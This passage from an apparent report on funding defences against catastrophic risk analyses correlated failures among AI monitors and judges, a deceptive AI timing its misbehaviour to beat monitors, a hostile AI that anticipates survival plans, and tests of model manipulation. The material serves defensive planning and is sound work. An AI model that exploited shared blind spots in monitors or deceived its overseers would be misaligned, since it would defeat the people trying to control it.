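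Researchers can therefore use overlap counts to help choose which defences to examine for correlated failure, but they can't estimate β without observing how often defences fail together.

### Programs written by separate teams

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately. A computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

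Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted.

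Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random cases. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. All the common faults that Knight and Leveson found in their first analysis affected programs from both universities, so separating the teams had not prevented them from making related mistakes. One possible reason is that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone.

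The experiment also shows where the beta-factor model can be too pessimistic. In that model, a common cause disables all the programs at once, but no case in the experiment made more than eight of the 27 fail.

Some supporters of N-version programming objected to the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had done. Knight and Leveson had studied only one program, and had originally concluded that N-version programming might still work but could be less reliable than the theory predicted.

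In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They used 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 of which produced a program that passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with an expected 115. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contained them. The mistake appeared across languages and agents.

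Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because a majority of their members made the same mistakes.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that a vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91 on a broader set of 224 programming problems. That was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. The figure was below 30% when all the programs came from the same model.

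### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Many proposed defences use one AI system to check another, so it matters whether different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one collection of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. In a larger collection of 349 models, the match rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

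Part of this agreement presumably comes from the questions, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The reason hardly matters to a safety planner, because a mistake that looks correct to every checker will get past all of them.

More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. Its measure of similarity adjusts for how often two accurate models agree simply because both are right.

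Goel and colleagues also tested how similarity between models affects supervision. When models judged other models' answers, they gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. In weak-to-strong training, the stronger model improved more when it differed more from its supervisor. If models keep becoming more alike, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training could become less effective at the same time. However, the evidence is correlational, and the similarity measure relies on multiple-choice questions.

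Researchers proposed "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, as a complement to training models to refuse harmful requests. Goel and colleagues note that later work found the two had similar effects. A matrix that listed both would count them as two defences, although they are closer to one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of AI judges loses through correlated errors. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences related, for example whether one followed from the other or contradicted it. Kohli used a standard formula for the number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth when the average correlation between their errors is φ:

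effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. As with the beta-factor model, adding more judges at the same correlation cannot raise the total above a limit, here 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. The average judge was wrong on about 325 items, so roughly 16% of an average judge's errors were shared by the whole panel. This is a crude estimate of β, and it exceeds the 10% upper end of the IEC 61508 range.

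The estimate may be too high for other tasks. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But Kohli found similar numbers of effective votes on other tasks, including one where the panel was right 89% of the time.

Later studies also found correlated errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.59 between different small models making rough numerical estimates, so 30 estimates are equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors were correlated even between language models and another kind of automated judge.

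The evidence is mixed on whether choosing models from different families helps. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more on their mistakes. But in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), errors were no more correlated between models that shared a training lineage than between models that didn't. A planner should probably measure how much two particular models' errors overlap instead of assuming that models from different families fail differently.

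### How the defences combine

The effect of correlated errors also depends on whether the defences decide by vote or any one of them can stop the danger. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When several models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

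If those models were safety monitors, and each error meant missing a dangerous action, a majority vote would miss 15.7% of those actions. Stopping the system whenever any monitor raised an alarm would miss only 1.6%. In their arithmetic, Dung and Mai assume the second arrangement, where one working layer is enough.

The stricter rule produces more false alarms. If each of 15 monitors wrongly flagged 5% of harmless actions, independently of the others, 54% of harmless actions would set off at least one alarm. Developers would be tempted to raise the threshold or ignore the alarms, which would remove the extra protection.

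All these measurements come from ordinary questions and programming tasks. Failures could be more strongly correlated among defences against a deceptive system, because it would not choose at random when to misbehave. They could also be less correlated among defences that work in very different ways, such as DNA screening and vaccine stockpiles.

Until researchers measure joint failures directly, a planner can calculate each row with several values of β. If a row has three defences that each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all three fail is 0.1% if they are independent, 0.2% if β is 1%, 1.1% if β is 10%, and 3.0% if β is 30%. The planner could use a low β for defences that have little in common and a high β for three versions of the same training method.

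## Choosing what to fund

A planner who has weighted the routes and checked which defences could fail together still has to decide which interventions to fund. An empty row suggests where to look but doesn't show what a grant would achieve there.

The decision takes five steps:

1. Estimate each intervention's marginal risk reduction, meaning the fall in total risk from adding it to the defences already in place.
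2. Estimate its cost.
3. Estimate how much money it would receive anyway.
4. Check how far its effects overlap with those of work that already has funding, and with those of the other candidates.
5. Compare whole sets of interventions that fit the budget, and choose the set that removes the most risk.

An estimate of how much a new defence would reduce risk has to start from the risk that existing defences leave. If a route carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and an existing defence stops half of it, a second defence that also works half the time, independently, reduces the risk by 2.5 percentage points, instead of the 5 it would remove on its own. If the second defence is still a research project with a one-in-five chance of producing anything usable, the expected reduction is only 0.5 points.

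The third estimate is easy to set too high or too low. Suppose a programme would lower total risk by 0.02 points for $2 million, and there is a 75% chance that someone else will pay for it, such as a foundation or an AI company with commercial reasons to do the work. A new grant then makes the difference only a quarter of the time, so it lowers risk by an expected 0.005 points. A second programme that costs the same, would lower risk by 0.01 points and has no other likely funder looks twice as good.

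But the other funder still has $2 million to spend. If it would spend that on something else that saves 0.008 points, a grant to the first programme is worth 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.75 × 0.008, or 0.011 points, slightly more than the second programme. So the planner has to guess both whether the other funder would pay for the first programme and what it would fund instead.

### A worked portfolio

Suppose four mutually exclusive routes carry risks of 12%, 4%, 2% and 1%. Three candidate interventions cost one unit of money each, and the budget is two units.

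| Route | Risk | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | – | Cuts by 15% | Cuts by 15% |
| B | 4% | Cuts by 20% | – | – |
| C | 2% | Cuts by 20% | – | – |
| D | 1% | Cuts by 20% | – | – |

X saves 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2, or 1.4 percentage points. Y and Z each save 15% of 12%, or 1.8 points. Counting marks puts X first, because it has three marks and the others have one each, but a budget of one unit would save more if spent on Y or Z.

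Ranking by points saved puts Y and Z at the top, so a funder working down the list would buy both. How much they save together depends on whether they prevent the same catastrophes:

| Set | Y and Z work independently | Y and Z stop the same cases |
|---|---|---|
| Y and Z | 3.33 points | 1.8 points |
| Y and X | 3.2 points | 3.2 points |

If the effects are independent, Y lowers route A from 12% to 10.2%, and Z then removes 15% of what is left, or 1.53 points. If Z works only in cases where Y has already worked, Z adds nothing. This could happen if Y and Z were two training methods with the same failure modes.

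Choosing Z over X as the second purchase gains 0.13 points if the effects are independent and loses 1.4 if they coincide. X is the better choice if the chance that they coincide is more than about 8.5%, and few planners could rule out a chance that high for two defences against the same route. But if X cut its three routes by a tenth instead of a fifth, Z would be the better second purchase unless that chance were above 54%.

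Counting marks also selects X and one of the others here, but only by luck, because it would have selected X even if routes B, C and D had carried almost no risk.

### Why ranking fails

Organisations often score their options for reducing risk, then fund them from the top of the list until the money runs out. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, shows that this fails to maximise the benefit when the options' risk reductions are uncertain and correlated, as they often are in practice. The scoring systems that Cox criticises, which include ones for terrorism, environmental hazards and weaknesses in computer systems, do not account for these correlations. Cox recommends portfolio optimisation, which evaluates combinations of options instead of scoring each one separately.

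Correlation between projects' successes doesn't matter if their savings add up and the funder cares only about the expected total. Suppose two projects address mutually exclusive routes, and each has a 50% chance of saving two points. The expected saving is two points whether their successes are correlated or independent.

Correlation between the projects matters in the worked portfolio because their benefits can't simply be added when both would prevent the same catastrophe. It would also matter to a funder who wanted to avoid achieving nothing. If each of two projects has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 25% if they are independent and 50% if they succeed or fail together. Cox's standard, expected utility, covers this case too because it can give extra weight to avoiding the worst results.

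### Searching for the best set

Computer scientists study a simplified version of this choice, called the budgeted maximum coverage problem. It starts with a list of weighted items and a collection of sets of those items, each set with a price. The task is to buy sets within a budget so that the items they contain have the greatest total weight, counting each item only once even if several purchased sets contain it. In a coverage matrix, the items are routes with their route weights, and the sets are interventions.

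The obvious approach is the greedy method of repeatedly buying whichever set adds the most new weight for its price. When all the sets cost the same, this achieves at least 63% of the best possible total. Suppose the budget allows *k* sets. Before each purchase, the *k* sets in the best solution would together add at least enough weight to close the gap between the current total and the best one, so at least one of them would close 1/*k* of the gap or more. The greedy method buys the set that adds the most, so each purchase also closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap. After *k* purchases, the gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ of the best total, which is 25% for two purchases and approaches 37% for many.

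The greedy method can miss the best set of interventions. Suppose four routes have weights of 3, 2, 3 and 2. Intervention P closes the first two, Q closes the last two, and R closes the two with weight 3. The greedy method funds R first, which covers a weight of 6, and then P or Q, which adds only 2, for a total of 8. Funding P and Q would close all four routes, for a total of 10. Because the best single intervention isn't part of the best pair, no ranked list can give the right answer for both a budget of one intervention and a budget of two.

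When prices differ, the greedy method can do much worse. Suppose the budget is ten units. A small project costs one unit and saves 0.2 points, while a large one costs all ten and saves 1.9. The small project saves slightly more per unit, so the greedy method selects it first, leaving too little money for the large one. Comparing the greedy result with the best single purchase catches this mistake.

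Most funders can check every combination instead of using a shortcut. Twelve candidates have only 4,096 possible combinations. Choosing five of the roughly 70 research agendas in the Shallow Review allows about 12 million sets, which a computer can still check quickly. Making the estimates is harder than searching the combinations.

The 63% guarantee also depends on assumptions that real interventions can violate. Partial coverage alone doesn't break the guarantee, as long as each new intervention adds less when others are already in place. But the guarantee also requires that adding an intervention never lowers the total, and an intervention that makes another route worse can do so.

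Some interventions are also worth more together. Suppose testing models saves nothing unless a regulator can act on the results, and the regulator can do nothing without tests, but together they save three points. A planner using the greedy method would value each at zero and fund neither.

A similar problem arises when routes are independent instead of mutually exclusive. In the earlier example of five independent routes at 10% each, closing the first cut the total risk by 6.6 percentage points. Closing a second would cut it by 7.3, because fewer other routes remain.

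### Spreading money or concentrating it

Funders often use simpler rules. One is to give every route an equal share, which is close to how people tend to divide money among categories. Another is to put everything into the largest route.

The table compares both rules with the best possible split for the four routes above. It assumes that each unit of money spent on a route cuts that route's remaining risk by 15%, so returns diminish.

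| Budget | Equal shares | All on the largest route | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 units | 5.3 points | 8.7 points | 8.8 points |
| 20 units | 10.6 points | 11.5 points | 13.3 points |
| 40 units | 15.3 points | 12.0 points | 16.5 points |

With 8 units, concentrating them all on the largest route is almost optimal, and the best split moves just one unit to the second route. With 40 units, concentrating is the worst of the three options, because the largest route has almost no risk left to remove. The best split gives the four routes 18, 12, 7 and 3 units.

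A funder should consider the whole field's budget, including what others have already spent. If other funders have spent 20 units in the best way, the risk from route A has fallen to about 1.5%, and route C has the highest remaining risk, at 1.7%. A new funder with one unit should spend it on route C, even though C started with only a sixth of A's risk.

### Prevention, response and resilience

A third rule is to strengthen the weakest defence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues provide a way to test it. In their model, a risk has to get past prevention, response and resilience to cause human extinction, so its probability is a product:

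*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe despite prevention, *g* is the chance that such a catastrophe becomes global despite the response, and *e* is the chance that such a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

Suppose *c* is 10%, *g* is 50% and *e* is 2%, which makes *p* 0.1%. Halving any of the three numbers halves *p*, so response isn't necessarily the best layer to fund, even though it is the weakest, with the risk getting past it half the time. Taking five percentage points off *c* halves the risk of extinction, while taking five off *g* lowers it by only a tenth, so comparing absolute changes is misleading. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking which of the three numbers people can halve most often with the available money.

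The weakest layer of defence may be the worst place to spend, because a failure probability close to 100% may be much harder to halve than a smaller one. For example, once a large asteroid has hit, a global catastrophe is very likely whatever people do. That is a reason to spend nothing on response and put the money into deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

The best layer to fund also varies between AI routes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe an engineered pandemic as a cascading risk, which grows in many steps and so gives people several chances to respond. They describe an AI agent that unexpectedly learns very fast and kills people as a "leverage" risk, where the damage grows in a few large jumps. This leaves few chances to respond, although blocking even one jump would help a great deal. Resilience may be weaker too, because an agent that is trying to kill everyone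 can anticipate plans for survival. On this account, outbreak detection is more promising to fund than a last-minute response to a hostile AI system, and more of the money spent on takeover risk should go to prevention.

Their case for funding all three layers rests on diminishing returns. Once the cheapest improvements to one layer have been funded, further money does as much good in the next layer. A small budget may run out before that point, so they think defence in depth tends to be best only for funders with relatively large total budgets.

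The model also measures only the risk of extinction. In the example, halving *e* lowers that risk from 0.1% to 0.05% but leaves the chance of a global catastrophe at 5%, while halving *c* lowers both. A planner whose rows start at several million deaths should therefore give prevention and response more weight than the formula does, because food stores for the last survivors are used after the death toll has passed that threshold.

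Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't say how to divide money between different risks, and they leave out interactions between layers. They note, for instance, that traffic restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment. They suggest extending the model by giving each risk its own three probabilities and specifying how each falls as spending rises. That would amount to a coverage matrix with numbers in the cells, but someone would have to estimate those numbers.

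### Leaving a gap empty

The asteroid example also applies to whole rows. Suppose the best available programme for route A cut that risk by 1% instead of 15%. It would save 0.12 points per unit, less than a tenth of what X saves. The right decision would then be to give the largest route in the table no new money, even if that looked bad.

Declining to fund a route because it seems intractable can be hard to defend in public, and it is easy to abuse, since funders can call anything unfamiliar "intractable". A cheap test is often better than a final decision. Suppose a study costs 0.1 units and has a 10% chance of finding a programme as good as Y for route A. If the funder's next-best purchase saves 0.6 points per unit, such a discovery would be worth an extra 1.2 points. The study's expected value is then 0.12 points, twice the 0.06 points the same money would save elsewhere.

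An empty row should come with a reason and a date for review. Without the reason, other funders may think everyone has overlooked it. The row needs a review date because tractability changes. Coefficient Giving, a large American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, says it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more worthwhile, and it was still catching up in 2025.

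### How funders describe their choices

*AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) is Coefficient Giving's appeal to other donors. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, its largest funding partner, provide a large share of philanthropic money for AI safety. Coefficient Giving thinks other funders could correct its blind spots and could very likely find valuable gaps it has missed. Some gaps are already known, since Good Ventures declines certain grants that Coefficient Giving considers outstanding, and some conservative policy groups may be a poor fit for it.

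Coefficient Giving says it can typically recommend grants to outside donors that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. It doesn't show the calculation, and it has an interest in attracting donors, but one of its reasons is easy to check with arithmetic. Many organisations want only a minority of their money to come from a single source. If a group accepts no more than half its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar from someone else allows Good Ventures to give another dollar.

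Good Ventures would have spent its matching dollar elsewhere, so the match adds value only if the group achieves more per dollar than that alternative. If the group achieves twice as much, and a dollar spent on the alternative is worth 1, then the outside dollar is worth 2 directly, plus 1 for moving Good Ventures' dollar. The total of 3 is within the claimed range.

Coefficient Giving sorts its grants by method: visibility into what AI can do, technical and policy safeguards, and the capacity of people and institutions. A planner can match some of its nine examples of funded work to routes to catastrophe. LAB-Bench, a test of biological abilities, addresses AI-assisted pandemics, and Redwood Research's work on controlling models that try to subvert their safeguards addresses AI takeover. None of the nine is mainly about a small group seizing power, but they are selected successes, so they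 don't show that Coefficient Giving funds nothing to address that route.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which often uses expert panels to allocate its money, recommended grants to 89 organisations in 2025. The grants totalled about $34 million, with roughly $29 million for AI and $2.6 million for biosecurity. These are estimates based on the organisations' websites, and the AI figure could be between $28.2 million and $30.6 million.

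A single category for AI, with about 86% of the money, is too broad to show gaps. Dividing grants by cause also separates money that belongs in the same row of the matrix. Biosecurity grants can protect against AI-assisted pandemics even if the recipients never mention AI, so a planner who looked only at the AI grants would underestimate the funding for that row.

Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) explains five grants as responses to two gaps in institutions. The first is that regulators lack the means to test advanced models properly. The second is that governments could dismantle the institutions that use the tests, or those institutions could duplicate one another's work.

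| Recipient | Grant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Tests of whether models manipulate people |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 organisations |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | Tests of manipulation for the EU AI Office |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and communications to protect Britain's AI safety institutions |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard of comparable test results |

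About 60% of the money went to tests for manipulation. Founders Pledge points out that Google was the only major developer to track manipulation as a formal capability in its safety framework, and that the EU AI Office, due to gain enforcement powers in August 2026, lacked the capacity to do the tests itself. Those are good reasons to think the work was neglected, but they don't show how much risk it removes, partly because manipulation is a step in several routes to catastrophe rather than a separate route.

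The two kinds of grant also depend on each other. Founders Pledge considers testing capacity worthless if the institutions that use it no longer exist or obstruct one another. If so, scoring the five grants separately would undervalue them, as it would the tests and the regulator discussed earlier.

None of these accounts includes a table showing which interventions address which routes to catastrophe. One divides grants by method, one by cause and one by institutional gap, so nobody can add up the grants in these categories to see how much money each route receives. A planner would have to assign each grant to the routes it addresses.

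### When several funders read the same table

A shared table would help with this but could lead funders to duplicate each other's grants. Suppose two funders each have one unit to spend on the worked portfolio, and Y can use only one unit. Both see that Y saves the most for a single unit, so both give to it. Together they save 1.8 points, when one grant to Y and one to X would have saved 3.2.

The opposite can happen too. If each funder assumes that the other will pay for something so obviously good, Y gets nothing.

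An out-of-date table can lead several funders to fill the same gap. The Shallow Review counts work up to November 2025, so a grant made the following month would not appear until a later edition. Until then, every funder reading it would see the same gap, even if it no longer needed their money. A table for funders should therefore list commitments and pending applications as well as finished work, and show how much more money each gap could absorb. Funders can then decide in turn, working out the best remaining option after each commitment.

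Grant recipients have similar trouble. According to Founders Pledge, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that can break into computer networks, dozens of AI safety and governance groups each had to follow the news and work out a response. They duplicated effort, missed opportunities and contradicted one another in public. The grant to Future Matters is meant to let such groups respond together.

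Funders can also coordinate too much. Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 individual donors on AI safety. If they all followed the same advice, they would avoid duplicating grants but would share any mistakes in it. Coefficient Giving is glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was independently funding some technical research while its own spending lagged. Funders can avoid some duplication and keep some independence by sharing what they have committed to fund but making their own estimates of what each intervention is worth.

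### Can AI models choose between proposals?

The procedure requires many judgements about which work is better, and using AI models to make them would save a lot of time. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models do this. They had a model write proposals for AI safety experiments, then asked experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred.

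The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Guessing would get 50%, so the model's improvement over chance was only about 37% of the human's. Each model's margin of error was about ten percentage points, and nearly all the other models scored too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

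Fable 5 scored higher, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. Funders often face that kind of choice, so the overall score may slightly understate how well the model would do for them. A commenter on *TASTE* also thought that both the researchers and the model could do better with more effort. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the model used little computation and couldn't search the web.

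Human researchers agreed with one another only an estimated 53% of the time before discussion. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues used only post-discussion scores that researchers felt strongly confident about, and to 77% when they also dropped pairs with similar scores. A real funding round includes these close calls, so a panel of experts would probably agree less than 77% of the time. Discussing disagreements before giving final scores seems worth the time.

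Models are much better at planning experiments on a given problem than at choosing the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight fixed problems in AI research and measured how much computing power they needed to reach a given result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. In political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

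*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared proposals by AI agents with what researchers went on to publish in 2026. It reports that the agents matched human communities on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This comparison is a poor test of whether agents can find neglected work, though, because few researchers publish on neglected topics.

Funding decisions are difficult partly because nobody can quickly check whether they were right. Anthropic has had AI agents develop fixes for alignment failures, and considers this work comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark measures whether a fix works. A funder choosing between alignment research and DNA screening has no such benchmark. Models can already do much of the other work, such as compiling lists of grants, drafting the matrix's cells and calculating the total for every affordable set of interventions. For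 now, people should still make the estimates that decide between the leading sets.
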